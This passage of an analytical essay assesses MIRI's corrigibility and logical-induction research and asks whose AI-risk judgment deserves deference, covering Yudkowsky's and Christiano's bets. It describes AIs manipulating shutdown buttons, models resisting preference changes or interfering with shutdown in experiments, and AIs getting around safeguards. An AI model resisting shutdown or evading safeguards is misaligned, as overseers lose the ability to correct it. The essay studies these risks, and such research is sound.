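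This version still fails because the correction makes up for any loss under the shutdown rule, so the AI has no reason to preserve its ability to shut down. If it writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it won't accept even a trivial delay to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. Armstrong's own version avoids this fault, but the AI then acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

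The AI also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which gives it a strange incentive to have the button pressed when it has bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But the AI could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the AI values this plan at 10 points and builds the arm. An AI that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment so that people would press it.

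Soares and colleagues also considered penalizing deception and manipulation, but rejected the idea because an AI that still benefits from misleading its programmers would look for ways to do so that the penalties don't cover. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

Their conclusions were more tentative than later uses of their work suggest. They did not prove corrigibility impossible. They suspected that no simple combination of the two scoring rules would work, but thought a different way of calculating consequences might fix the problem with the coin. They expected that the eventual theory would probably look nothing like theirs and might not treat the AI as maximizing a utility function at all. They presented their attempts as instructive failures that suggest further research. Christiano later found this attitude missing in Yudkowsky.

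Others did take the research further. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposed AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argued that such AIs could give warning of dangerous abilities and that developers could overcome the risk of an AI manipulating people into switching it off.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) proved one result that helps MIRI and another that helps Christiano. The first is that an AI maximizing a single stream of reward cannot always meet all five of the 2015 requirements. It fails in settings where it can tamper with its reward and where its reward function mistakenly scores catastrophes as good. The second is that an AI with five separate goals behaves corrigibly in a simple game in which it can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. The goals, in strict order of priority, are waiting for human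 approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding drastic side effects, and doing its task. The higher goals carry so much weight that success at the task can't make up for violating them. A longer version of the game also covers AIs that build other AIs.

The proof assumes that developers can state these goals precisely and get an AI to pursue them, at least approximately. In the simple game, the first goal directly rewards the AI for waiting, so the designer builds in much of the corrigibility. Nayebi therefore hasn't shown how to make a language model corrigible. But Nayebi, an outsider, made progress on the formal problem by trying a structure that MIRI had not. Christiano thought MIRI's failure gave little reason to rule out this kind of progress.

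### Logical induction

MIRI did better on a problem about reasoning. Ordinary probability theory describes uncertainty about an unseen coin toss, but not about something a person could work out with enough time, such as the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, that follows from mathematics, so the rules of probability require a perfect reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a real reasoner, human or machine, has to make sensible guesses before finishing the calculation.

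*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these guesses as prices in a market. A share in each mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a 50% chance. The reasoner passes the test if no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited amount to lose can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices.

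For example, suppose the reasoner keeps charging 20 cents for claims that some far-off digit of π is a 7. About one in ten of these claims is true, so a trader who sells the shares gains an average of 10 cents on each and can keep selling forever. To pass the test, the reasoner must lower its price to about 10 cents. Similar arguments show that it also learns to predict what computer programs will do before they finish running, and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that all these properties follow from the single condition about traders, and gave an algorithm that satisfies it.

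The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the very long run. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Soares suggested how the theory might eventually help with alignment. An AI that learns what people want by watching them should not conclude that a chess player who blunders wants to lose. It needs a model of someone who hasn't worked out all the consequences of a move, and logical induction describes such a reasoner in idealized form.

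This result counts against the least charitable reading of Christiano's remark, that MIRI could not solve hard problems. Philosophers and mathematicians had discussed the difficulty since at least 1950, and MIRI found an elegant partial answer. But it does little to make MIRI's failure with corrigibility more informative, because one success in pure mathematics does not show how often MIRI would succeed at a different kind of problem. None of the alignment work described so far has used logical induction to make an AI system safer.

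### Open Philanthropy's reviewers

The most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's research came from Open Philanthropy, a funder. In 2016 it found the work especially difficult to evaluate and set up a review of five papers and results from 2015–16 that MIRI considered among its best. It then gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016), Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought the agenda had limited potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research. They agreed that it was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

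Ten of those years have passed, and the leading AI systems all use deep learning, so the advisers' condition now looks likely to hold. But they were judging how useful the research would be, not whether MIRI was right about the danger.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied to assessments of three of the papers. Four Open Philanthropy advisers and eight outside experts had taken part. One outside reviewer wrote that the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The same reviewer admitted to not having read the papers carefully and expressed enthusiasm for the general area. Another was "not extremely impressed" by a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. Soares agreed that this paper was not compelling by itself. He thought it mattered because its method conflicted with one in another MIRI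 paper, and the attempt to reconcile the two led to logical induction.

One of the internal advisers raised a more basic objection to MIRI's work on the paradoxes that arise when a system tries to prove that its own proofs are reliable. The adviser expected real AI to reason by rules of thumb, using logic only when it helps, and doubted that these paradoxes would matter. Soares answered that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work. That is a reasonable guess but hard to test, and Soares granted that people generally manage to trust their own reasoning without solving the paradoxes.

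He also wrote that choosing which unresolved questions to pursue was a matter of mathematical intuition, which is very hard to pass on. He hoped that others could judge MIRI's intuitions more objectively as it built up a record of solving problems or failing to. MIRI solved one problem within weeks of his writing this, but its record on alignment itself was poor enough that it later gave up technical research as its main activity.

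MIRI's funding is weak evidence of the quality of its research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) records a grant of $3.75 million over three years, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2019) records another $2.65 million over two. But an earlier, much smaller grant had also rewarded other things, such as MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem, so the increase need not mean that reviewers had come to admire the research.

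Yudkowsky could cite the review as evidence for his claim that the field cannot recognize progress, because a serious funder with a dozen expert readers struggled to tell whether MIRI's work was any good. But this difficulty also counts against MIRI, because if experts could not tell, MIRI's belief that its researchers were working on the right problems depended heavily on the researchers' intuition.

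### A year on Soares's team

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes the work from the inside. Kwa joined MIRI in September 2022, soon after the public dispute, as one of three researchers whom Soares loosely mentored. The team later grew to six. It began by trying to describe the sharp left turn more precisely and ended up studying idealized forms of goal-directed thinking. Kwa recalled that the team usually took up a problem, decided it was intractable or beside the point, and dropped it after a few days to a few months.

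After a year Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with what the team had produced. Nobody on the team had much research experience. Soares met them for about four hours a day, but only one week in six. He kept most of his detailed ideas to himself because he feared they could help people build more capable AI. The secrecy rules also made it hard to discuss the team's own ideas with outsiders, since someone first had to work out which ones came from Soares's. When the team finally talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if they had talked to him earlier.

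Kwa also described becoming afraid to disagree, because Soares looked distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood. Kwa still believed the team would have done no better without Soares, since the purpose of the project was to learn his way of thinking.

Other members were more positive. Jeremy Gillen had learned more in six months than in any other part of life, and gained respect for logical induction after running into the problems that motivated it. But Gillen, too, called the project a failure when judged by whether it solved any part of alignment. Vivek Hebbar was still excited about a direction that had started in June. Peter Barnett was disappointed with the results but felt much more able to see why a proposed alignment method would break. Barnett's report counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's doubt that anyone can teach the ability to find lethal difficulties, although Barnett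 had learned to recognize difficulties Soares already knew about.

Soares replied that the account left out how the project began. Hebbar had asked him for mentorship, and he had reluctantly agreed to give the team occasional attention. He also said that Kwa kept hoping to learn abstract research skills by studying small language models. He wrote that if he had seen a way to solve alignment like that, he would have been doing it himself.

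Given his reply, the year is a poor test of MIRI's best researchers but a better test of whether MIRI could bring new people into its kind of research. Recruitment matters for Soares's estimate that the directions MIRI supported would need about a century. Even if ten people were doing this work, more than he had counted, a century of it would be 1,000 person-years, which the roughly 600 technical alignment researchers of 2025 could supply in less than two years. On those numbers, MIRI-style research looks badly understaffed.

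The calculation assumes that ten times as many researchers would make ten times as much progress. Kwa's team spent several person-years and produced no impressive research, mostly because its members were inexperienced and could not easily learn what Soares wanted. More people might help much more if they had experienced supervisors and could discuss their work openly, but MIRI had few such supervisors and its secrecy limited discussion. So although the century fairly describes how slowly one small group worked, it is a poor estimate of how long a well-organized field would take to solve the problem.

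Kwa left MIRI wanting to work on problems with quicker feedback, and thought theory alone might never explain intelligence, just as early theorists of heredity made limited progress until others obtained images that revealed the structure of DNA. A reader replied under *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* that early conceptual work deserves serious investment, and Kwa partly changed position on the historical examples. Christiano and Wentworth had a similar disagreement about whether to begin with problems that researchers can already state clearly.

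### What a failed attempt can teach

MIRI's defense is that it learned from how its attempts failed. Raemon (2025), who had worked on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reproduced parts of the book's online material in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. Raemon recalled a sentence from an earlier draft saying that the real reason MIRI was so confident the problem is hard was the technical intuitions it gained from working on corrigibility. Raemon was quoting from memory and could no longer find the sentence, so it may not be MIRI's considered position. But it is close to what Christiano had guessed about Yudkowsky three years earlier, and Raemon thought it belonged in the book.

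The online material describes workshops at which mathematicians from different backgrounds, one of whom had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, tried the problem without finding a strong solution. MIRI concedes that this did not exhaust the subject, and that humanity has put far more effort into string theory. It argues that the repeated failures are still informative, because if minds had a natural form that let people correct them, researchers might hope to see a simple version of it in small mathematical models. Instead, they kept running into problems, and real-world complications would not make the task easier.

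MIRI argues that solving problems means finding ways around obstacles, including any safeguards that get in the way of an AI's goal, so the thinking that makes an AI useful also helps it get around safeguards. This argument is more general than the mathematics and would keep some force even if someone solved the shutdown problem in theory, because developers would still have to train the solution into a system that is very good at getting around obstacles.

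The weakest step is the claim that real-world complications can only make the problem harder, because simplifying a problem can also remove the feature that makes it solvable. A commenter under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* compared MIRI's argument to an older machine learning theory based on how many different patterns a model could fit. That theory seemed to imply that very large neural networks would memorize their training examples and fail on new ones, but in practice they often do well on new examples. The commenter had read most of MIRI's public work on corrigibility, and thought research strong enough to support the book's claim would look like 20 such papers, each weakening the assumptions in a different way, proving what is impossible and listing the ways around it.

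Jan Kulveit, who had entered Yudkowsky's corrigibility challenge, objected to the assumption that a capable AI maximizes expected utility. He argued that humans, companies and language models don't, partly because it would take too much computation. Others replied that expected utility theory is still the best theory available and has proved useful in economics. But the best available theory can still be unreliable about AI, and the 2015 paper had already raised the possibility of abandoning it. Another commenter thought that utility indifference with a known correction already solves the narrow problem of switching an AI between two goals.

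MIRI also cites as evidence a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, which MIRI says informed people had expected since the 2000s. A critic in the comments pointed to later work in which models of similar ability did not do this, which suggests that the behavior depends on more than intelligence. The critic also discussed tests by Palisade Research in which models interfered with a shutdown mechanism. Neel Nanda had concluded that the models were mostly confused about their instructions. A Palisade employee answered that some models still interfered after repeated, explicit instructions about what took priority. These results show that current models can resist shutdown, but not that greater intelligence makes such resistance hard to avoid.

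Max Harms had proposed making corrigibility an AI's only ultimate goal, so that no other goal competes with it. An AI that was nearly corrigible might then help its developers correct the remaining faults. Harms agreed with MIRI that corrigibility conflicts with the usual reasons for an AI to seek power and protect its goals, and considered the approach too risky to bet the world on. But Harms did not know whether corrigibility or those opposing pressures would prevail, and did not see why Yudkowsky and Soares were so sure. That uncertainty seems right, because MIRI's failures identify a real conflict that any solution has to deal with but are much weaker evidence about whether a solution exists.

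In January 2024, MIRI announced its turn toward policy and public outreach in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, where it applied the same pessimism to its own work. This makes it hard to accuse MIRI of holding others to a stricter standard, but the standard could still be wrong. If Christiano is right that Yudkowsky gives up on lines of research too soon, MIRI may have given up on its own too soon as well.

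### Which charges depend on MIRI's experience

MIRI's lack of solutions is irrelevant to any charge that other people can check for themselves, just as an inspector can find a crack in a bridge without being able to design a better one. It matters when MIRI asks people to accept a conclusion because of what its researchers learned by trying to solve the problem.

| MIRI's claim | What it mainly rests on | Effect of MIRI's weak record |
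| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed | Observation of the field | None |
| There is no plan | What organizations have published | None |
| The field can't recognize progress | An argument about missing feedback | Little |
| Most agendas miss the hard part | A reading of each plan, and a theory of how AI will develop | Little on the reading, more on the theory |
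| Others can't find the difficulties unprompted | Yudkowsky's judgment of his own and other people's ability | Weakens it |
| Corrigibility is unworkable | MIRI's failed attempts, and an argument about goals | Weakens the first part considerably |
| Research on a given technique won't help | Yudkowsky's sense of how research goes | Weakens it considerably |

The claim that most agendas miss the hard part is the most difficult to classify. Anyone can read a plan and see whether it addresses the sharp left turn, and several researchers Soares criticized agreed that theirs did not. Whether such a turn is coming depends on how minds work, which MIRI spent years studying. Kwa's team set out to make the idea more precise with Soares's help. A year later, Kwa found Soares's original post natural rather than vague, but gave it less than an 80% chance of being basically right. He also did not regard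 the turn as a well-defined way for alignment to fail.

Christiano's objection therefore most weakens the claims that make MIRI more pessimistic than the rest of the field. Many researchers already agreed that people drift toward easy problems and that existing plans were inadequate. To conclude that failure is nearly certain, Yudkowsky also needs to know that researchers who have not yet tried will fail to overcome the obstacles, and MIRI's experience is too small a sample to show that.

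## Whose judgment deserves deference

MIRI's failed attempts at corrigibility don't justify near-certainty that alignment will fail, so intuition must account for much of Yudkowsky's remaining confidence. Christiano wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations with clear arguments, but then makes assertions much stronger than the arguments support. Readers who accept the stronger assertions are deferring to Yudkowsky's judgment, since his arguments alone don't support them.

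Christiano also asks readers for some trust. He stated most of his disagreements without argument, and his belief that trial and error will teach people a lot about alignment rests partly on his sense of how research usually goes. Readers who can't judge Yudkowsky's and Christiano's intuitions directly need other evidence about whose are better.

### Intuition and prediction

Richard Ngo thought that if Yudkowsky understood his ideas well enough to justify his confidence, he would have found it easier to spell them out. A commenter disagreed, arguing that experts can have correct intuitions they can't yet put into words, and that their confidence should depend on how likely they are to be right, not on how easily they can persuade others. The commenter accepted that people who don't already trust the expert may still ask for an explanation.

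Ngo and Christiano wanted a reason to trust Yudkowsky's judgment where they couldn't follow it. A chess master may see at once that a move is bad and need several minutes to say why, but spectators have reason to trust that judgment because the master wins games. Christiano agreed that intuition can justify high confidence without an explanation, but thought it should usually lead to better predictions, including the many small ones people make whenever they get something done. Ngo had pressed Yudkowsky for advance predictions. Yudkowsky seemed confused about why Ngo cared, and Ngo took this as a sign that Yudkowsky's intuitions were less solid than Yudkowsky believed. Ngo added that if Yudkowsky had further ideas about intelligence that he was unwilling to publish, he should say so.

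Yudkowsky had given his answer in a 2021 exchange with Ngo, which introduces a later discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky. He argued that different kinds of theory call for different kinds of evidence. Astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity to find Neptune, but nobody doubts probability theory for lacking a similar discovery. Ngo replied that he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky's central idea, about how goal-directed minds work, was precise enough to predict anything. He compared it to the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which concerns how people's beliefs about a market change the market. Ngo would have preferred a full explanation, but Yudkowsky found that hard to give, so Ngo asked for predictions instead.

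Yudkowsky is right that a general theory of goal-directed thinking need not forecast next year's benchmark scores. But he uses the theory to conclude that AI built with current methods will probably kill everyone, and that claim about the world needs its own evidence. Christiano noticed that many of Yudkowsky's predictions concern a later stage of AI, so nothing that happens before then counts against them. They may still be true, but until then outsiders can judge them only by the arguments.

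Christiano allowed that people can also develop good intuition without forecasting anything, as a mathematician does by proving many theorems and gaining a reliable sense of which ones are true. But when two such mathematicians disagree about a theorem, they settle it by looking for a proof. Christiano's view was that if Yudkowsky's intuitions are of this kind, Yudkowsky should be giving more careful arguments and answering objections to them.

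### Christiano's offer to make forecasts

Christiano argued that if Yudkowsky had learned as much from the past 20 years as he believed, he should be able to predict the future systematically better than people who don't share his intuitions. Christiano offered to forecast against Yudkowsky on any questions Yudkowsky considered relevant, or to pick some himself, and expected to do slightly better. He didn't think Yudkowsky had demonstrated his understanding in other ways either, such as by achieving technological goals, running projects that depend on practical details or making good everyday predictions.

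Christiano and Yudkowsky had already tried to find bets in November 2021. Christiano was willing to bet on almost anything, from language models and computer vision to industrial robots. Yudkowsky replied that he thinks the future is mostly hard to predict, with rare exceptions. He has also written that he avoids turning his intuitions about when AI will arrive into probabilities, because he fears the numbers would be worse than the intuitions.

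Bets are also hard to find because both men expect the next few years mostly to continue recent trends, so ordinary years give little evidence about which of them is right.

EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play, seemed at first to separate their views. Yudkowsky wrote that if the result was true, it falsified Christiano's view of AI progress. He had initially thought the gain over earlier programs was between tenfold and a hundredfold, but an outside estimate put it at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, which would make this one nothing unusual. DeepMind then published similar results, so outsiders had not overtaken it after all. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that Christiano had won "a Bayes point", a unit of credit for giving the actual outcome a higher probability. Someone who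 expects surprises loses a little credit each time nothing surprising happens, and has to earn it back when something does.

### The Higgs boson and the basement

Christiano also cited two older predictions about how science works. In November 2009, Yudkowsky predicted that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, a particle that their explanation of mass required. *Eliezer apparently wrong about higgs boson* quotes his reason: he didn't think modern physics had "its act sufficiently together" to predict an undetected field responsible for mass. Rolf Andreassen, a particle physicist, bet him $25 at even odds. According to the LessWrong community's *Bets registry*, Yudkowsky would win if the 2014 edition of a standard physics reference contained no five-sigma evidence of any Higgs boson, meaning a signal that chance alone would produce about once in 3.5 million tries. The edition did contain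 such evidence.

One lost bet at even odds is weak evidence against a forecaster. The reason Yudkowsky gave for betting is more relevant, because he was judging from outside whether a scientific field knew what it was doing, as he later did with alignment. But physicists had decades of successful experiments behind them, which alignment researchers lack, so he could have been too harsh on physics and still be right about alignment.

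The other miss comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined that a small team would combine a few deep insights with published research and write a program able to improve itself, "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data, and the companies building the leading AI systems in 2026 spend billions of dollars on both. By November 2021, Yudkowsky no longer expected a small team to overtake the large companies, though he still thought it possible. He also thought arguing with Hanson had made him too conservative about how soon AI would arrive.

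This mistake matters more for alignment than the Higgs boson does, because if a small team made a sudden breakthrough, researchers would have few of the weaker systems that Christiano was counting on them to learn from.

### Garfinkel's list of past forecasts

On the same day as Christiano's reply, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. That April, Yudkowsky had published an essay that presented humanity's extinction as almost certain. The essay contained few new arguments but caused a strong reaction, which Garfinkel took as evidence that many people were deferring to him.

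| Example | Garfinkel's objection | Reply from Yudkowsky's defenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nanotechnology, 1999 | He expected it by 2010, and human extinction by default | He was about 20 and has disowned everything he wrote before 2002 |
| Building AGI, 2001 | His institute expected its own AI to surpass humans around 2008 or 2010 | The same text calls this "only a guess" that depends on funding |
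| The debate with Hanson, 2008 | He was confident that AI would leap ahead suddenly, in one place and with little computing power | A sudden leap may still come, and Hanson made poor predictions too |
| Early arguments for AI risk | He treated them as nearly decisive despite large gaps | The basic argument was already strong enough |
| Coherence arguments, mid-2010s | He used theorems about rational choice to support claims about how AI would behave | He never claimed the theorems were enough by themselves |
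| Learning from mistakes | He had not publicly taken these misses into account | He had admitted the early ones and still holds the later views |

A MIRI employee who disliked Garfinkel's post conceded that it was "very dumb" to have believed in 2001 that the institute's first untested idea would produce AGI. The employee also agreed that Yudkowsky deserved to lose credit for not foreseeing the success of deep learning, compared with people such as Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. But the employee objected that Garfinkel treated open disputes as established errors. The objection is fair for the middle three examples, which persuade only readers who already agree with Garfinkel about AI.

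Garfinkel said in the post that his examples were cherry-picked. He hoped this was fair because many people already respected Yudkowsky highly, and because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. Still, a list of someone's worst forecasts doesn't show how often they are wrong. One commenter was confident that they could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism, the charitable movement whose forum hosted Garfinkel's post.

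In a later comment, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported his main conclusion. He said he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed an impression of repeated overconfidence, and written down the first examples that came to mind. He still thought they suggested a bias toward dramatic predictions. He rejected a comparison between the nanotechnology forecast and a foolish school essay, because few people that age start an organization to stop a new technology from killing everyone within a decade.

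Ngo objected more to Garfinkel's conclusion than to his examples. He thought that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided large claims. He would defer more to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views than to almost anyone else's, while allowing for his overconfidence. Garfinkel answered that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't always the best judge of whether it is true. Some pioneers are early because they become confident before the evidence justifies it. Ngo's argument is a good reason to read Yudkowsky closely, but not to adopt his probabilities, which Ngo didn't recommend.

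### The case against modest epistemology

Yudkowsky had already written a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, about when to trust one's own judgment over that of apparent experts. Its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), discusses when people should think they may be able to do something unusually well. In the book, he argues against modest epistemology, the habit of deferring to apparent experts. The blog Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2017) loosely describes modest epistemology as reluctance to believe that one knows better than the average person.

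Yudkowsky argues that people should not expect to outguess the price of a large company's shares, because anyone who finds a mistake in the price can make money by trading until it disappears. Many other institutions don't reward people for correcting mistakes, so a good idea can go unused even if it is easy to find. He therefore wants people to examine the incentives in each case instead of following a general rule about trusting experts. One reader agreed in *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, but found this fairly obvious and had never come across the extreme modesty that Yudkowsky was attacking.

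This reasoning supports Yudkowsky's right to disagree with the alignment field, since he has an account of how its incentives lead researchers astray. It gives nobody else a reason to defer to him, because an outsider can be right that a field works badly and still be wrong about what it has missed. It also doesn't excuse him from making predictions. Ngo told Yudkowsky that he was attributing too much modesty to Ngo, and that Ngo wanted predictions for the same reason people ask each other to bet, which is to separate real forecasts from explanations made up afterward. Bets are especially useful to someone without conventional credentials, because winning one doesn't require any.

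Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him and has often warned against it. Some readers still took Yudkowsky's claim that only he could write the list as a demand for deference. The MIRI employee considered Yudkowsky one of the people most worth deferring to, but thought people deferred far too much, including to him, and should spend more time developing their own understanding.

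### The Olympiad bet

The search for bets in 2021 produced one clear disagreement whose outcome is now known. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six difficult problems. Someone pointed out that the forecasting site Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 under the rules of a proposed challenge. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds and settled on 8%.

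In early 2022, Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to earn gold within the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. He gave a separate 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth. He invited Yudkowsky to name a figure higher than 16%, which would earn Yudkowsky more credit if AI won, and later treated the 16% as final. Christiano addressed some confusion about the deadline on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, noting that Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, which is a looser condition.

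In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores. Each company's model solved five of the six problems and failed on the sixth. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky had given AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor, or one bit of credit in Christiano's terms. Someone who had trusted the two equally on such questions should now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. If AI had failed to win gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano thought a smaller update would also be reasonable, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

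Yudkowsky won the comparison, but he had still given a gold medal only a 16% chance. One commenter gave it 30%, citing only an intuition that it would be easier than most people thought. That forecast was better than either of the two being compared, and the commenter had done what Ngo and Christiano asked for by putting a number on a hunch before the result was known.

Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The change would be somewhat smaller if AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. So by his own account, the result should have moved him toward Yudkowsky on the pace of AI.

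Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts of whether an AI would win a Math Olympiad gold medal have little bearing on the quality of alignment research. Christiano described his forecast as an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and thought that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. Someone who accepts every charge in *AGI Ruin* and someone who rejects them all could give the same probability of a gold medal, and in that case the result would not be evidence for or against the charges. The one indirect connection is that faster progress leaves alignment researchers less time, which makes the lack of a plan more serious.

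A useful bet about alignment research would be on, for example, whether a training method that removes deception from one generation of models still works two generations later. Christiano's published odds on ARC's own research are closer to this kind of bet.

### Flaws, probabilities and funding

People who defer to Yudkowsky or Christiano need to be clear about which questions they are deferring on. In 2022 Christiano put the chance of losing control to AI at about 20%, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's probability of doom was around 95%. A reader who weights the two estimates equally gets an average of 57.5%. Doubling Yudkowsky's weight because of the Olympiad raises the average to 70%, although a mathematics contest is very weak evidence about whether AI can be aligned.

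Claims about flaws in a plan require the least deference, because a critic can usually describe a flaw and let others check it. Trust matters mainly for deciding whose objections to read first, and for flaws that a critic senses but can't yet state, as was the case for Soares with the sharp left turn. Critics earn that trust when other people reject their objections at first and later find that the objections were right. False alarms should count against them, because anyone who says that every plan will fail will be right about the bad ones.

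Yudkowsky deserves to be heard on flaws in alignment techniques. Ngo thought the 19 agreements at the start of Christiano's reply were strong evidence of Yudkowsky's good record. But Yudkowsky's judgment deserves less weight on techniques he doesn't follow closely. Christiano called him unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and "mostly ignorant" of the state of that field.

Deferring to someone about the probability of catastrophe requires evidence that they are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Nobody can show this for human extinction. The best substitute would be a long series of scored forecasts on related questions, such as when AI will gain a certain ability or how often safeguards will fail. Yudkowsky lost on nanotechnology and the Higgs boson, conceded over EfficientZero and won on the Olympiad, but these results are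 far too few to support a figure like 95%. Christiano's record against him is also too short to establish 20%.

Ngo doubted that such numbers affect many decisions, but Rohin Shah gave an example in which they do. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone secures humanity's future only if AI doesn't destroy it anyway. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50%, the long-term value of that work falls by half. At 95% it falls by a factor of 20, and at 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, by a factor of 10,000. Ngo replied that a funder should not adopt one of Yudkowsky's numbers without the rest of his outlook. Yudkowsky also seems to think extra money for alignment would achieve very little, so in his view, moving money there from pandemic prevention might not help.

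Ngo preferred to divide resources among several outlooks according to how much trust each deserves, and to spend each share on whatever matters most under that outlook. In one example, he supposed Yudkowsky gave the main claims behind his research a 90% probability, while Ngo and everyone else gave them 10%. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and gives it 30% of the weight ends up at about 20%, only twice Ngo's figure. Shah accepted the general approach but put more importance on the weights than Ngo did, because raising an outlook's share from 10% to 20% doubles its resources and could double the number of newcomers who start out on the research its supporters recommend.

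Ngo would set the shares by asking how well each person's past advice would have worked out. Shah thought this would be a better guide than a person's stated beliefs, if anyone could apply it. He rated it 7 out of 10 for how well it tracks future impact, but only 1 out of 10 for how easy it is to evaluate. He rated stated beliefs 3 and 5 on the same measures.

Yudkowsky's best advice was to start working on alignment, which he urged long before most people took it seriously. Shah agreed that this had probably done good on balance, but was unsure how much. He had heard several machine-learning researchers dismiss the subject because of Yudkowsky, and other people might have started the field without him. Yudkowsky's advice about which research to do looks worse, given how little MIRI's program achieved. Christiano helped develop training on human feedback, which AI companies now use widely,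 although researchers disagree about whether it made AI safer or mainly more useful. Given these records, a funder could sensibly pay Yudkowsky to critique proposals without letting him decide which ones get money.

### Who defers to MIRI in 2026

Yudkowsky never spoke for most of the field. A reviewer who later returned to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* wrote that most people working on alignment had held beliefs closer to Christiano's and mostly still did. Prominent researchers who have since stated their views, including Shah, Lindsey and Christiano, also rely on their own reasons.

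More people outside the alignment field could withhold judgment on Yudkowsky's points about it, as lc did. An outsider who can't tell whether alignment researchers recognize progress doesn't have to take the word of either MIRI or the researchers.

People who treat Yudkowsky as an authority mostly cite how early he was to the subject. One commenter on Garfinkel's post considered him the best person to listen to about AI risk from about 2004 to 2014, and among the ten best after that, but also called him overconfident and a poor listener. The Olympiad result slightly strengthens the case for taking him seriously on the pace of AI. Support for MIRI's campaign to halt AI development is a poor measure of how many people defer to him, because someone who accepts Christiano's 20% estimate could easily want a halt too.

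MIRI now mostly addresses people who have to defer to someone. In 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares were writing for researchers who could argue with them, but most readers of their 2025 book, and most politicians, can't check a claim about how training generalizes. Scientists signed the statement that opens MIRI's revised list, which is a good reason for a layperson to take the risk seriously. But signing it didn't commit them to MIRI's near-certainty, so a reader who adopts that near-certainty is still relying on the judgment of Yudkowsky and Soares.
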